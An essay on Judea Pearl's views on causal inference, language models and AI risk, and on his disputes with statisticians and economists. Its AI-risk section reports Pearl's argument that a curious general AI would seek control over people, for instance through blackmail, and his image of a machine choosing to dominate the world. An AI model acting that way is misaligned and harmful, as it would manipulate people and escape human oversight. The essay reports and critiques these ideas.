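Pearl's tweets about ChatGPT prompted a hobbyist on LessWrong to build a test for chatbots. The software generates a random causal diagram of any size, describes it in words, and adds questions about what would change if somebody intervened on one of the variables. It also computes the correct answers, which the user compares with the chatbot's. In the diagram A→B→C→D, for example, setting C from outside changes D but not A or B. A system that relied on association would say that all three change, because all three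 vary with C in ordinary data.

The hobbyist was already satisfied that language models could do causal inference but wanted more conclusive data. The hobbyist also worried that a good test might help people build more capable systems. The post proposes the test but reports no scores.

Random diagrams matter because of an argument Pearl has long made. *The Book of Why* proposes a "mini-Turing test", in which a machine is given a simple story and must answer causal questions about it as well as a three-year-old. Pearl argues that a machine couldn't pass by storing a list of answers, because the number of possible questions grows so fast that no memory could hold the list. A machine that passes must therefore have some compact representation of causes and effects. He repeated this in The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, a podcast interview from the summer of 2026, but said that language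 models get around it: "you steal from the Internet".

Language models can't copy the answer to a question about a random causal diagram from their training text, because ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10^18 diagrams and almost none of these can have appeared there. A model that answers reliably at that size must be applying some general procedure, and by Pearl's own argument this should count as having the ability to reason about causes. Tiehen rejects that inference. He expected language models to pass the mini-Turing test eventually, and thinks this would discredit the test, because they could pass without grasping interventions or counterfactuals. But if the procedure works on new diagrams, it is hard to say what more Pearl could require on his own terms, since his theory of interventions is also a procedure for manipulating diagrams.

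Even a perfect score would leave one of his criticisms standing. The test supplies the diagram, and a scientist usually has to find it.

### The view in 2026

In the 2026 interview, Pearl stressed finding the diagram. He said that language models "do not violate the restriction of the ladder", which corrects the 2023 wording. Their input consists of doctors' conclusions about patients who smoke or don't smoke, rather than direct observations of those patients, so it contains information from the higher rungs, along with its writers' biases. He called a language model an average of all the judgments that people have put on the Internet, and saw both wisdom and danger in relying on one.

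Pearl also proposed a new test of whether a system can work as an automated scientist, given raw data on patients, smoking and cancer and allowed to choose some experiments. He thought today's models would fail "without access to the Internet articles".

The test has a flaw. Pearl admits that a language model given only raw observational data "will be in the same difficulty as you are", so failing that part wouldn't distinguish machines from people. Human scientists also read articles, so a fairer version would hide the names of the variables to keep both sides from using what others had written. It would also give a person and a machine the same budget for experiments. The ladder of causation can't be used to predict the result, because experiments would give both of them rung-2 data. Pearl's expectation that the machine would lose is a forecast about engineering that the theory can't support.

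Pearl said that nobody has decoded how language models summarise human knowledge. If so, it is hard to be as sure as he was in 2023 that they contain no causal model. A network trained to predict text about firing squads, drugs and car repairs might do better if it represented what causes what. Pearl's argument from the data can't rule this out, so whether it happens is a question for people who study the inside of networks.

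Ryan Peterman, the host, asked about a robot that plays with toys at random and feeds the results into a language model. Pearl replied, "That is indeed the danger," and didn't say that this would fail. Peterman later asked whether a fleet of robots that ran experiments and pooled their findings could supply some of what was missing. Pearl answered "Sure", and added that he still wanted to know how people do it.

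Pearl doubts that language models alone will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that acts and converses as people do. On the podcast *Making Sense with Sam Harris*, he said he didn't think more data and larger models would "lead over the hump that we need to cross". His own route to AGI combines language models with the mathematics of interventions and counterfactuals, and he sees no obstacle to this combination. The language models would do the statistical work on rung 1, estimating the properties of a distribution from a finite sample. This is an odd job for them, since he had just attributed their success to the higher-rung knowledge in their text, and many other programs can estimate distributions from tables of numbers.

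### AI risk

Pearl's view of AI's dangers changed at about the same time as his view of the ladder. "I used to feel safe about AI", he told Mackenzie in 2023. He had compared intelligent machines to teenagers, who think faster than their parents and mostly turn out well because education mostly works. He gave up the comparison because these teenagers would be a hundred million times faster and have access to a hundred million times as much knowledge. He said he didn't know how to begin to talk about controlling them.

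Pearl treated ChatGPT as a smaller danger, separate from general AI. He said dictators or greedy businesses could already use it to distort information and control people, and he wanted some regulation to prevent this. He had no such proposal for general AI, and said he didn't know what a committee set up to regulate it would do.

In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie hoped that the ability to compare what it did with what it might have done, and so feel something like regret, would help a machine behave ethically. In 2023 Pearl still expected engineers to use counterfactual logic to build regret and responsibility into general AI, but he no longer trusted this to be enough. He compared such machines to *Homo sapiens*, who he said wiped out the other human species. He imagined a machine trying out the idea of dominating the world, deciding that it's fun, and carrying on.

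By 2026 Pearl had a more definite argument. Babies are born with a craving to control their surroundings, and they play with their toys until they know which ones make a noise. Pearl thinks this curiosity is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. A robot that had it would find that its surroundings include people it doesn't control, so it would try to control them, for example by blackmail. People could build a robot without curiosity, but he says it would be like a monkey that wants bananas and never wonders how they grow, and so would not reproduce human intelligence.

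The weak point in Pearl's argument is its first step, that intelligence needs a craving for control. His evidence is the difference between babies and monkeys, but monkeys are more curious than he allows. Around 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow found that rhesus monkeys would repeatedly take apart mechanical puzzles with no reward. Wanting to understand something is also different from wanting to control it. Astronomers, for example, study stars they can't control. The baby in Pearl's example calms down once it works out that the green toys make a noise and the yellow ones don't, which doesn't require dominating anything. Pearl also says that people often settle for an illusion of control, as when they sacrifice to a god for rain. His argument gives a reason to worry about machines with an open-ended drive to control their environment, but it doesn't show that every generally intelligent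 machine must have that drive.

Pearl isn't always gloomy either. In the same interview he wondered whether a robot might turn out to be a just and almighty god, said he was thinking about this for the first time, and added that maybe it would be good.

His fears are in tension with his research, since the causal reasoning he wants to give machines is, by his account, part of what would make them dangerous. He complained to Mackenzie that ChatGPT had slowed progress towards general AI by drawing resources away from "the correct way of doing AI". When Mackenzie suggested that this might be a good thing, he answered that he was torn. He said it was perhaps a blessing that ChatGPT was "so stupid" and society so intoxicated with it.

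In November 2026 Pearl signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a criticism of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The statement accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that led the effort, announced the statement on 18 November in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Anthropic went public the next day, and by 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter.

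The website lists Pearl's name, prize and university, but gives no signatory's reasons for signing. The other names don't indicate his reasons either, because the signatories hold opposing views on AI development. They include the founder of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems, and Guillaume Verdon, whom Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, identifies with e/acc, a movement that wants to speed it up. The statement's warning about loss of control matches what Pearl has said since 2023. But when Peterman mentioned that people running companies such as Anthropic expected rapid progress within three to five years, Pearl complained of claims about machine consciousness that nobody had defined or tested, and said of such talk, "I don't buy this".

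## Disputes with statisticians and economists, and how others judge the advocacy

Most of the statisticians and economists Pearl argues with already accept his main claim, that data alone can't answer a causal question. They dispute whether they needed him to point this out, and whether a diagram is the best way to state the additional assumptions required.

### Andrew Gelman

The review of *The Book of Why* that Pearl criticised in his January 2019 tweet was fairly warm. In *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie*, Gelman (2019) called the book's examples great and agreed that statisticians often think too little about where their assumptions come from. But he objected to its portrayal of statisticians. Pearl and Mackenzie write that statistics became a "model-blind data reduction enterprise", which Gelman, who had been fitting models for 30 years, called "just bullshit". He recommended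 that Pearl recognise that regression, hierarchical models and machine learning solve real problems in causal inference.

Pearl refused, because none of these tools can represent a causal assumption. A hierarchical model that places pupils within schools and schools within districts, for example, records only which group contains which. Gelman replied that he had meant the tools together with the assumptions that give them a causal meaning, and Pearl called this "a great relief".

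They still disagreed about how researchers arrive at those assumptions. Pearl suspects many of them assume whatever would justify the regression they already planned to run. He offered a toy problem in which education raises skill and skill alone determines salary. A researcher who puts both education and skill into a regression will find no effect of education, because education makes no difference to salary among equally skilled people. To find the effect of education, the researcher has to leave skill out. A diagram makes this obvious by showing skill on the path from education to salary. Pearl invited Gelman's readers to solve the problem without a diagram and later noted that nobody had tried. This is weak evidence, since people ignore blog challenges for many reasons, and Pearl thinks users of potential outcomes could solve it but aren't in the habit of turning a story into assumptions.

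Gelman said he had toy problems of his own. He also rejected the publisher's claim that Pearl's calculus gives scientists "the ability" to tell whether a drug cured an illness, because scientists had been answering such questions long before. Pearl replied that they had done it by trial and error, not mathematical analysis. Both statements can be true, because a doctor can correctly adjust for stone size without having heard of the back-door criterion. The criterion explains why that adjustment is correct and when it would be a mistake.

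A deeper disagreement came up in the comments, where Gelman explained his doubts about causal discovery by writing that in the problems he works on "everything is connected to everything else". The remark also applies to diagrams that researchers draw themselves. If no arrow can be left out, an accurate diagram will often have too many arrows for researchers to identify any causal effect from it. Pearl could reply that every causal estimate treats some influences as negligible, and that a diagram at least shows which ones.

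Pearl and Gelman argued again in May 2022, after Gelman wrote that "causal" is what statisticians say "when we're not trying to model the process". Pearl replied in *What statisticians mean by ‘Causal Inference’* (2022) that people in his field use the word when they are trying to model the process. He also asked what a mechanistic model has that a structural causal model lacks.

Gelman's point was partly about how the term "causal inference" is used. Statisticians and econometricians tend to reserve it for studies that measure an effect without modelling how it comes about, as a randomised trial can. That leaves out a pharmacologist's equations for how a drug moves between parts of the body, even though they can be used to predict what a higher concentration will do and are causal by anybody's definition. In *When thinking about causal inference, mechanistic or process models are important*,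 Gelman (2025) wrote that Pearl hadn't seemed to understand this usage and that his own title may have been misleading. He also wrote that he had come to think a causal effect without a model of its mechanism is rarely useful. On this point he is now closer to Pearl than to Donald Rubin, who taught him causal inference in 1985. As for Pearl's question, a structural causal model with its equations filled in can be a mechanistic model, but a bare diagram isn't one, because it doesn't show how large any effect is.

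### Imbens, Rubin and unconfoundedness

In November 2021, a month after the economist Guido Imbens won a share of the Nobel prize, Pearl posted a thread quoting a definition by Imbens and Rubin. It concerned unconfoundedness, the assumption that lets users of potential outcomes estimate an effect from observational data. Pearl argued that nobody can judge whether such an assumption is true. In symbols, it is

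(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ W | X

W is the treatment a person received, Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes that person would have with and without it, and X stands for the person's measured characteristics. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". In the kidney stone example, Y(1) is the result of open surgery and Y(0) is the result of keyhole surgery. The assumption is then that among patients with stones of the same size, the operation a patient got is unrelated to how that patient would have done under either operation.

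The assumption is hard to judge directly because nobody sees both outcomes for the same patient. Pearl says that it is "none other than the back-door criterion", which one can check by following the arrows in a diagram. It holds in the kidney stone diagram, but it would fail if the surgeon were added as a second, unrecorded common cause, because that would open another path. Pearl compares the two notations to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which can describe the same straight lines, though only the first makes it easy to compute the area of a square.

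Pearl's case is strongest for variables that look harmless, such as the pre-treatment variable described earlier that creates bias when one adjusts for it. Few people would notice the problem by thinking about the independence of Y(0), Y(1) and W, but they could find it by applying a simple rule to a diagram.

But "nobody can judge" is an exaggeration. If a city awards school places by lottery among applicants with the same priority, anyone can see that the assumption holds for winning a place, because the lottery takes no account of how a child would do. Pearl's diagrams also need a lot of judgment. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and for each pair the researcher has to decide whether to draw an arrow and whether to suspect a hidden common cause. The advantage of the diagrams is that a subject expert can consider these smaller questions one at a time.

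Imbens (2019), in an essay comparing causal diagrams with potential outcomes, grants that diagrams aim to express assumptions in the way researchers think about causes, but gives several reasons why economists have preferred potential outcomes. One is that potential outcomes fit the models economists already use. A demand curve lists how much people would buy at each possible price, although only one price occurs. Another is that users of potential outcomes insist that a cause must be something one could manipulate, which suits economists who want to advise on policy. Pearl disputes the history behind the first reason. He says economists originally thought in terms of functional relationships between variables, and that potential outcomes came late to the field. The demand curve example doesn't favour either side, since the curve is a function whose values are potential outcomes.

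Imbens's work with Joshua Angrist, who shared the prize, provides a better argument. Suppose a lottery decides which young men the army drafts, and a researcher wants to know how military service affects later earnings. Some men would serve whether or not they were drafted, and others would avoid service either way. Imbens and Angrist showed how to estimate the average effect on those who serve only because of the draft, provided that no man would serve only if he were *not* drafted. An arrow from the lottery to military service shows that the draft affects service, but not in which direction for each man, so it doesn't express that condition. Pearl's equations can express it, but a researcher who has to write it down separately may see less reason to draw the diagram.

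### Lord's paradox

Pearl wrote in January 2023 that Lord's paradox had been the subject of "endless debates with statisticians and trialists throughout 2022" on Twitter. He didn't name them, but the medical statistician Stephen Senn had been arguing with him about it since 2018 and published another criticism in October 2022.

The paradox goes back to the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who described it in 1967. In the version that Pearl and Senn discuss, a university has two dining halls with different diets and weighs its students in September and June. With invented numbers, the results might be:

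| | Hall A | Hall B |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight in September | 60 kg | 70 kg |
| Average weight in June | 60 kg | 70 kg |
| Average June weight of students who weighed 65 kg in September | 62.5 kg | 67.5 kg |

One statistician sees that the average gain is zero in both halls and concludes that the diets have the same effect. Another compares students who started at the same weight, finds that those in Hall B end up 5 kg heavier, and concludes that the diets have different effects.

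In *Lord's Paradox* (2019), a post on his blog, Pearl sides with the second statistician. He assumes that heavier students tend to choose Hall B and that nothing else affects both the choice of diet and the final weight. Starting weight is then the only confounder, so the analysis should adjust for it. The average gain is zero in both halls because two effects cancel out. Hall B's diet adds 5 kg, but its students started 10 kg heavier, and in these data each extra kilogram at the start goes with half a kilogram less gain.

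The same table would have to be read differently in Lord's original version, which compared men and women instead of two halls, because starting weight is then partly a result of sex. Pearl concluded in *Lord's Paradox Revisited* (2016) that both statisticians are right in that case because they answer different questions. One estimates the total effect of sex on weight gain, which is zero, and the other estimates its direct effect with starting weight held fixed, which is 5 kg.

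Senn (2019), in *Red herrings and the art of cause fishing*, objected that the university has only two halls. The second statistician starts from the June difference of 10 kg and subtracts a multiple of the September difference:

10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5

The 0.5 comes from comparing students within a hall. But if Hall B housed the rowing team, its students would probably stay about 10 kg heavier whatever they ate, so the right multiple would be 1 and the effect of the diet would be zero. Estimating how starting weight carries over between halls would require data from many halls.

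Senn simulated 20 pairs of halls in which one diet made students 5 kg lighter. When halls also had random effects of their own, some pairs seemed to favor the first diet and others the second, often with great apparent precision. When he removed the hall effects, every pair favored the same diet.

Pearl agreed, saying that every causal conclusion rests on untestable assumptions and that his diagram rules out the rowers by stating that starting weight is the only confounder. He called Senn's concerns about standard errors irrelevant because the two statisticians would still disagree if the samples were infinite. Senn asked whether he meant infinitely many students or infinitely many halls, since adding halls would have removed the contradictions in the simulation but adding students would not.

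That is a good answer, as Pearl's next step shows. When asked on Twitter, he drew a second diagram in which the hall also affects weight, for example because Hall A gives free advice on dieting, and said one would then have to adjust for the hall as well. But nobody in Hall A eats Hall B's diet, so there is nobody to compare. Pearl explains the paradox, which is that two sensible methods give different answers, but Senn is right that a university with these data would have learned very little about its diets.

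In *Lauding Lord* (2022), Senn described four ways the university might have run the study and doubted that diagrams could tell them apart. Diagrams can distinguish some of these designs. If the university assigns students to halls at random, for instance, the arrow from starting weight to hall disappears. But two of the designs produce the same diagram even though they require different calculations of uncertainty. Both assign diets to individual students at random, which removes the same arrows, but one balances the diets within each hall and the other ignores halls. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland had pointed out this kind of limit in the comments on Senn's 2019 post. He sided with Pearl on teaching, though, because most of the researchers he meets need to learn the basics of causation before they worry about variances.

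### Trials and individual patients

The biostatistician Frank Harrell objects more broadly to using causal calculus in clinical trials. In *Statistical Models Answer the Fundamental Clinical Question and Provide Clinical Trial Estimands* (2026), he argues that a trial in which each patient gets one treatment can't show whether a particular patient would have done better on the other. Pearl agrees, since this is a question on the third rung. Harrell concludes that trialists should instead ask how outcomes tend to differ between treatments for patients of a given type. He does accept that estimating the effect among patients who actually take their assigned drug requires causal calculus.

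Pearl would rather use more data. Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized decision making*, proposed combining trials with records of patients who chose their own treatment. Suppose that in the trial described earlier, 50% recover on either treatment, while outside it half of patients choose the drug, half refuse it, and everyone recovers. The choosers then account for all of the 50% who recover when everyone gets the drug, so the refusers would all have stayed ill on it. By the same reasoning, which requires both sets of data, the choosers would all have stayed ill without it.

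In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid and Senn called the approach "dangerously misguided" and defended ordinary statistical decision theory, which compares the likely results of each treatment given what the doctor knows about the patient. This would work in the example if the trial had recorded which treatment each patient preferred. Among patients who preferred the drug, everyone who got it would have recovered, and no one who went without it would have.

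The combined method is useful when nobody recorded preferences, but it requires trial patients to resemble those outside the trial, and trialists are wary of assuming they do. In a passage that Harrell quotes, Dawid and Senn write that a trial gets its value from comparing like with like and "not from representativeness". Pearl took some notice of trial practice in March 2023, when he and Mueller, citing Senn, adapted their method to a restriction on what trials can provide (*Personalized Decision Making under Concurrent-Controlled RCT Data*).

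In a friendly Twitter exchange with the data scientist Sean Taylor in March 2020, Pearl said that causal inference is used to determine what to estimate, and statistics is then used to estimate it. He and Gelman had agreed on much the same division of labour the year before. Senn's example of the halls shows where this division fails, because a diagram can indicate that students should be compared within a hall when the data contain no such comparison.

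### Tone, credit and influence

Some of Pearl's opponents also admire his work. Senn calls Pearl's work on causation "original, profound and important", and Gelman told Pearl that his account might be the best available for some readers. In *The Causal Inference Revolution and Statistical Reasoning*, Pepinsky (2019) called *The Book of Why* "a gem of a book".

Some of the people who dispute Pearl's claims also object to his tone. In *Rothamsted Statistics meets Lord's Paradox* (2018), Senn recommended Pearl and Mackenzie's book but found its claim about statisticians "rather irritating". Gelman thought the book insulted generations of social scientists by thanking three colleagues for bringing social science into "the age of causation". His more serious complaint was that Pearl had attributed to him something he had never said, that one can make progress on causal problems without first establishing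 that the effect can be identified. Pearl did agree to stop describing Gelman as frightened of toy problems.

Pearl can be sharp and still keep a discussion going. In a 2018 debate with Kevin Gray, a marketing scientist, he joked that Harvard's statistics department had a five-mile no-fly zone for causal diagrams. He also admitted that announcing a "Causal Revolution" had risked sounding pretentious, but said he had thought it necessary. The editors of KDnuggets called the debate "informative and respectful" in *Statistics, Causality, and What Claims are Difficult to Swallow* (2018).

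Critics also call him stubborn, which helps explain why his 2023 concession about language models surprised people. The LessWrong post about it was titled *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind*, which is a compliment but also refers to his reputation for stubbornness.

Another objection is that Pearl gets too much credit for causal diagrams compared with Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines of Carnegie Mellon University. Their 1993 book, *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, presented algorithms for inferring diagrams from data and a way to compute the effects of interventions. The objection is fair to anyone who credits Pearl with the whole approach, though the back-door criterion and the do-calculus are his. Pearl traces the idea back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, and told Gray that he had succeeded because he took Wright seriously, not because he was smarter than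 others.

In July 2026 Pearl posted that it was a mistake for AI labs to hire philosophers, and the philosopher Seth Lazar responded. Pearl had told Gray in 2018 that philosophers and statisticians had tried for centuries to solve problems that causal diagrams now solve. Even if that is true, his post is odd, because Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, who helped develop the diagrams, all worked in a philosophy department.

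It is hard to tell how much Pearl's posts have changed what researchers do. Causal inference has grown, and in *Causal Inference (CI)* (2023) Pearl cited the Nobel prize for Imbens, Angrist and David Card as a sign of its rising status. But economists in that tradition mostly work without diagrams, and Imbens notes that Angrist's influential textbook with Jörn-Steffen Pischke contains none. In a 2010 commentary, which the blog The Incidental Economist quoted at length, Imbens wrote that diagrams had had "virtually no impact on practice in economics". He thought Pearl blamed this on closed minds, and replied that economists had quickly adopted other new methods, including Rubin's. In 2019 he made a milder claim, that diagrams hadn't "yet" caught on very much.

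The evidence that the posts themselves had an effect is anecdotal. They prompted the hobbyist's causal test for chatbots, and someone on Twitter pointed Senn to a paper that might bring random effects into causal diagrams. A commenter on Gelman's review praised Richard McElreath's recorded statistics course, but for its use of diagrams, which doesn't show that the tweets had any effect. In *Addendum on Lord's Paradox* (2026), a post on a personal blog, a writer who had doubted that a causal model helps with the paradox now accepts that it does, but thinks Pearl drew the wrong diagram.

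In 2019, Pearl noticed that the statisticians among his followers had "liked" Senn's criticisms, and he wasn't sure that his reply had convinced them. He had been more confident about the book's effect in June 2018, a month after it came out, when he told Gray he believed it had already doubled the number of statisticians who could resolve Simpson's paradox. He gave no count from before or after.
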